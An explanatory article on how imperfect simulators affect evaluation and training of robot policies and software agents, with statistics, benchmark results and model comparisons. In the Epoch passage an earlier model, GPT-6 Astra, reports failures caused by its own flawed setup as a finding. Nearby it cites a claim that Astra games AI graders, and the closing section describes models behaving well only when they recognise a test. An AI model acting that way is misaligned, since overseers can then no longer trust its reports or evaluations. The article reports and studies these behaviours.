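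Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available video simulator, and found that its images often became unrealistic when the robot touched an object. This made it hard for people to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. The resulting ranking of the policies was poor, with an MMRV of 0.22. Their results don't show whether the errors usually helped or harmed the policies.

Google DeepMind has used its own video model, Veo, to build simulated tests. According to Wang, Syed and colleagues, these simulate both ordinary and unfamiliar situations to assess a policy's safety as well as its performance. This could be useful for situations too dangerous to stage with a real robot, but predictions about those situations are also the hardest to check. The system is closed-source, so other researchers can't easily test it.

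### How many attempts does a test need?

Real tests are also uncertain, because a policy can be lucky. If a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate may be different. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values. Its lower end, *p*<sub>L</sub>, is the true rate at which 63 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=63}^{70}\binom{70}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{70-k}=0.025$$

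The lower end of the range is about 80.5%. The upper end, where 63 *or fewer* successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, is about 95.9%. So the robot might fail as often as once in every 5 attempts or as rarely as once in every 24. The range assumes that the attempts are independent and that test conditions are like those in deployment.

Comparing two good policies takes far more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 90% and 85%, engineers would need nearly 700 attempts with each policy. At six minutes per attempt, as in the navigation tests, each policy would need almost 70 hours of testing.

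Simulated attempts are much easier to run than real ones. Ten thousand of them would measure a 90% success rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but this is the success rate in the simulator, and the simulator's errors affect it.

The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on so few policies. With only five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99, by a standard approximation. More attempts with the same five policies would make each score more precise but would not remove this uncertainty.

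Another option is to automate tests on real robots. *AutoEval* does this with little supervision and reports that it cut the time people spent on testing by more than 99%. Its rankings closely matched those from tests run by people.

### What if engineers train policies to pass the test?

Most policies in the robot-arm tests had learned from real recordings, so they had little chance to exploit the simulator's errors. If engineers use the same simulator to train policies or choose between them, the correlation between simulated and real success may no longer hold.

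A policy's simulated score *S* can be written as *S* = *R* + *e*, where *R* is its real score and *e* is the simulator's error for that policy. If *R* and *e* are independent, and their standard deviations are σ<sub>R</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub>, the correlation between simulated and real scores is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Suppose existing policies differ a lot in real skill (σ<sub>R</sub> = 20 points) and the simulator's errors are small (σ<sub>e</sub> = 5). The correlation between simulated and real scores is then 0.97. Engineers now train new policies in the simulator. These have similar real skill (σ<sub>R</sub> = 5), but some have learned to exploit the simulator much more than others (σ<sub>e</sub> = 20). The correlation falls to 0.24, although the simulator has not changed.

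Results from *SimFoundry* show a real case in which the ranking broke down. Ranawaka and colleagues trained two models on either simulated or real demonstrations of the marker task, then tested each version in both places:

| Model | Training data | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub> | Simulated | 16% | 4% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Real | 4% | 48% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Simulated | 60% | 20% |
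| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Real | 20% | 60% |

The correlation across these four policies is about −0.35, compared with 0.915 for the three models trained on real demonstrations of the same task. An engineer who chose the policy with the highest simulated score would get one that succeeds in 20% of real attempts instead of 60%.

The researchers made the same comparison for two other tasks, for six comparisons in all. The version trained on simulated data did worse in reality in all six, although in simulation it did better in five and tied in one. For stacking dishes, the difference in reality was only 4 percentage points, or one attempt out of 25.

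The reversal doesn't prove that the policies exploited errors in the simulator's physics. Only the policies trained on simulated data had encountered the simulator's images before, which may have given them an advantage in simulation. Selection by simulated score may also have contributed, because the researchers tested these policies in simulation throughout training and used the best version of each on the robot.

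Engineers can check for this problem by measuring the correlation again with policies trained in the simulator. They can also set aside some real tests and never use them to choose between policies.

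## Do software agents trained in simulated environments have the same problem?

Software agents can misread data much as robots do, though it is harder to tell how often simulated training is the cause. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by clicking on web pages, calling other programs or writing to people. An untrained agent working in a real shop would issue wrong refunds and annoy customers, so developers build substitutes, including copies of websites, mock tools such as an email account full of invented messages, and customers played by a second language model. The agent learns by trial and error in these simulated environments, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Developers also test agents there.

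*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, a widely used test with 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set at an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as which item to return. The agent gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing its database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

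The terms used for robots carry over:

| | Robot in a kitchen | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where the pan is and what it weighs | The contents of the database, and what the customer wants |
| Observation | Camera images and joint angles | The customer's messages and the results of database searches |
| Action | A command to the motors | A reply, or a change to the database |
| Dynamics | How the pan moves when the gripper pushes it | How the database changes and how the customer reacts |

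Suppose a customer writes to a software agent, "I want to return the pan." In training, simulated customers who had bought two pans always gave an order number, so a message without an order number meant the customer had bought only one pan. The agent learned to process such returns without asking. A real customer with two pans may not think to give the number, and the agent can then refund the wrong pan.

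### Why might code and mathematics transfer better than office work?

Lee extends the comparison between walking and hammering to computer work, arguing that AI can become superhuman at a task if developers can reproduce the task in a training environment. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at Go by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules stayed the same when it faced a person. Programming languages such as Python also have exact rules for what a program does. In mathematics, developers can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes.

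In these cases, the training environment contains the actual software. A Python program can run in training just as it will run later, so there is almost no dynamics gap, and the check that produced the reward remains valid after deployment. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a client will trust a proposal. Lee argues that almost every white-collar profession involves other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate, and therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

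Programming falls only partly on the easy side of this division, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong for the system it has to join. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring model training for the company's researchers, but in only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run finished models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures are weak evidence against Lee, since writing that code may just be harder and staff choose which tasks to give the agents.

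### How realistic are simulated customers?

Two studies from 2026 tested the part of Lee's argument that concerns people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then gave the same role to 31 language models and kept the agent, GPT-5.2, the same. GPT-4o was one of the simulated customers:

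| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Luck may account for some of the difference, since the second figure is the highest of 31, but most of the general-purpose models also produced rates above 63.6%. Four models built to imitate users or human conversation produced lower rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

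Making the simulated customers more lifelike was difficult. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. When the researchers told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic check was also a poor guide to whether the customer thought the task was done. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The customers could also be wrong, since they may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong record. Later audits found errors in some τ-bench tasks as well. But an agent trained with this check as its reward would learn to pass it, whatever the customer thought.

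Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. When people in the United States replaced the simulated customers, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

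The way the researchers chose the tasks could explain part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail all five runs about one time in six, so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. Task selection is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, and a task with an unrepresentative score of 60% would more likely be easier than it looked. Still, three tasks per level is a very small sample.

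These errors partly cancel in an average. The six levels average 50% in simulation and the agent averaged 45.2% with people, a difference of about 5 points, but the typical difference at a given level was 15 points. The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

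A single simulated customer also represents some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. These results typically differed from the simulated ones by 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. The study accounted for age, education and experience with AI, but it can't separate the effects of race and dialect because the groups differed in both.

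Both studies measured a gap in testing, and neither compared an agent trained with simulated customers to one trained on real conversations. An agent that learned from simulated customers who volunteer every detail could plausibly fail to ask real customers for missing ones, but these results don't show how often that happens. They also don't show whether testing with simulated customers would rank several agents in the wrong order.

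### Can imperfect environments still teach general skills?

A training environment doesn't have to be exact to be useful. The robot Spot navigated a real lobby after training in a simulator that left out its leg physics. Similarly, a software agent that practises with unrealistically polite customers may still learn to check the database before it answers. If such habits are general enough, errors in any one environment will matter less.

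Some evidence comes from Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic says is much better than earlier versions at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes a company video in which robots controlled by the model unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. On RoboDojo, a test with a two-armed robot, the model scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But RoboDojo's robot is simulated, so the score doesn't show how well the skill transfers to physical robots, and the video doesn't give a success rate.

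Paid work provides stronger evidence. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent reached that standard in 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November it was 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The projects included logos, sound effects and architectural drawings, and developers are unlikely to have built an accurate simulation of each kind.

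This is progress on office work that a strict reading of Lee's argument would not have predicted. However, the index leaves out client conversations and jobs that last for months, which Lee considers hardest to simulate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about this index and two other tests. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

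The improvement could also come from better environments rather than more general skills. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Companies rarely publish enough about their training to tell the two explanations apart.

### Two models with the same score and different results at work

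GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on an index that the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. Epoch also tested both models on tasks from its own work, where Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models in the test met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task.

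Each percentage is the share of items met on a checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In the October round, the earlier model GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. The flaw in the experiment had caused them, although a missing answer often means that a model has failed.

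Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that required judgement. This is what one would expect from Lee's argument, but the clearly defined tasks may also have been easier, or the checklist may have suited them better.

The 17-point difference is even harder to interpret. A robot's performance gap compares one policy on the same task in simulation and in reality. Epoch's index and its work tasks differ in subject, length and grading, so subtracting one score from the other would not measure this gap for either model. The result shows that models that tie on the index can perform differently on Epoch's work, but not that Astra's training environments were less realistic than Fable's.

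An index can hide differences in skill that have nothing to do with simulation. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra scored higher overall, 166 to 164, but lower on software, 164 to 167. If Epoch's work draws more on one skill than the index does, two models can tie on the index and perform differently on that work.

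Chance may also contribute. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. If the November round had as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 0 to 34 points.

Other tests put the models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks Astra first on GDPx, a test of eleven specialised fields, although Astra was weak at software engineering. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, GDPx puts models in simulated workplaces, such as a mock company purchase with about 2,000 files.

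A software agent with this problem might lead other models in a simulated workplace and trail them in a real one. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz suggests something close to this, writing that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is a commentator's impression, and the order of two models can also change for more ordinary reasons, such as the software they run in. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in ShellBench, a test with mock emails, calendars and chats, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 when both ran in a program called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software.

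To test the training explanation directly, developers could train two copies of one model, one with simulated customers who volunteer every detail and the other with more realistic simulated customers. Both copies would then serve the same real people. Any difference between the copies would come from either the training environment or chance.

### Models that recognise a test

A simulated environment can also make it obvious that the model is being tested. The customers may be unusually polite, for example, or the company may have no history before that morning. A model that picks up on such signs may behave differently when they are present, even without any intention to deceive. If training rewarded careful behaviour only in environments with these signs, the model may have learned to be careful only when it sees them. A good result then shows how the model behaves in settings that look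 like tests, but is weaker evidence about how it will behave in use. More tests of the same kind won't help, because they contain the same signs.
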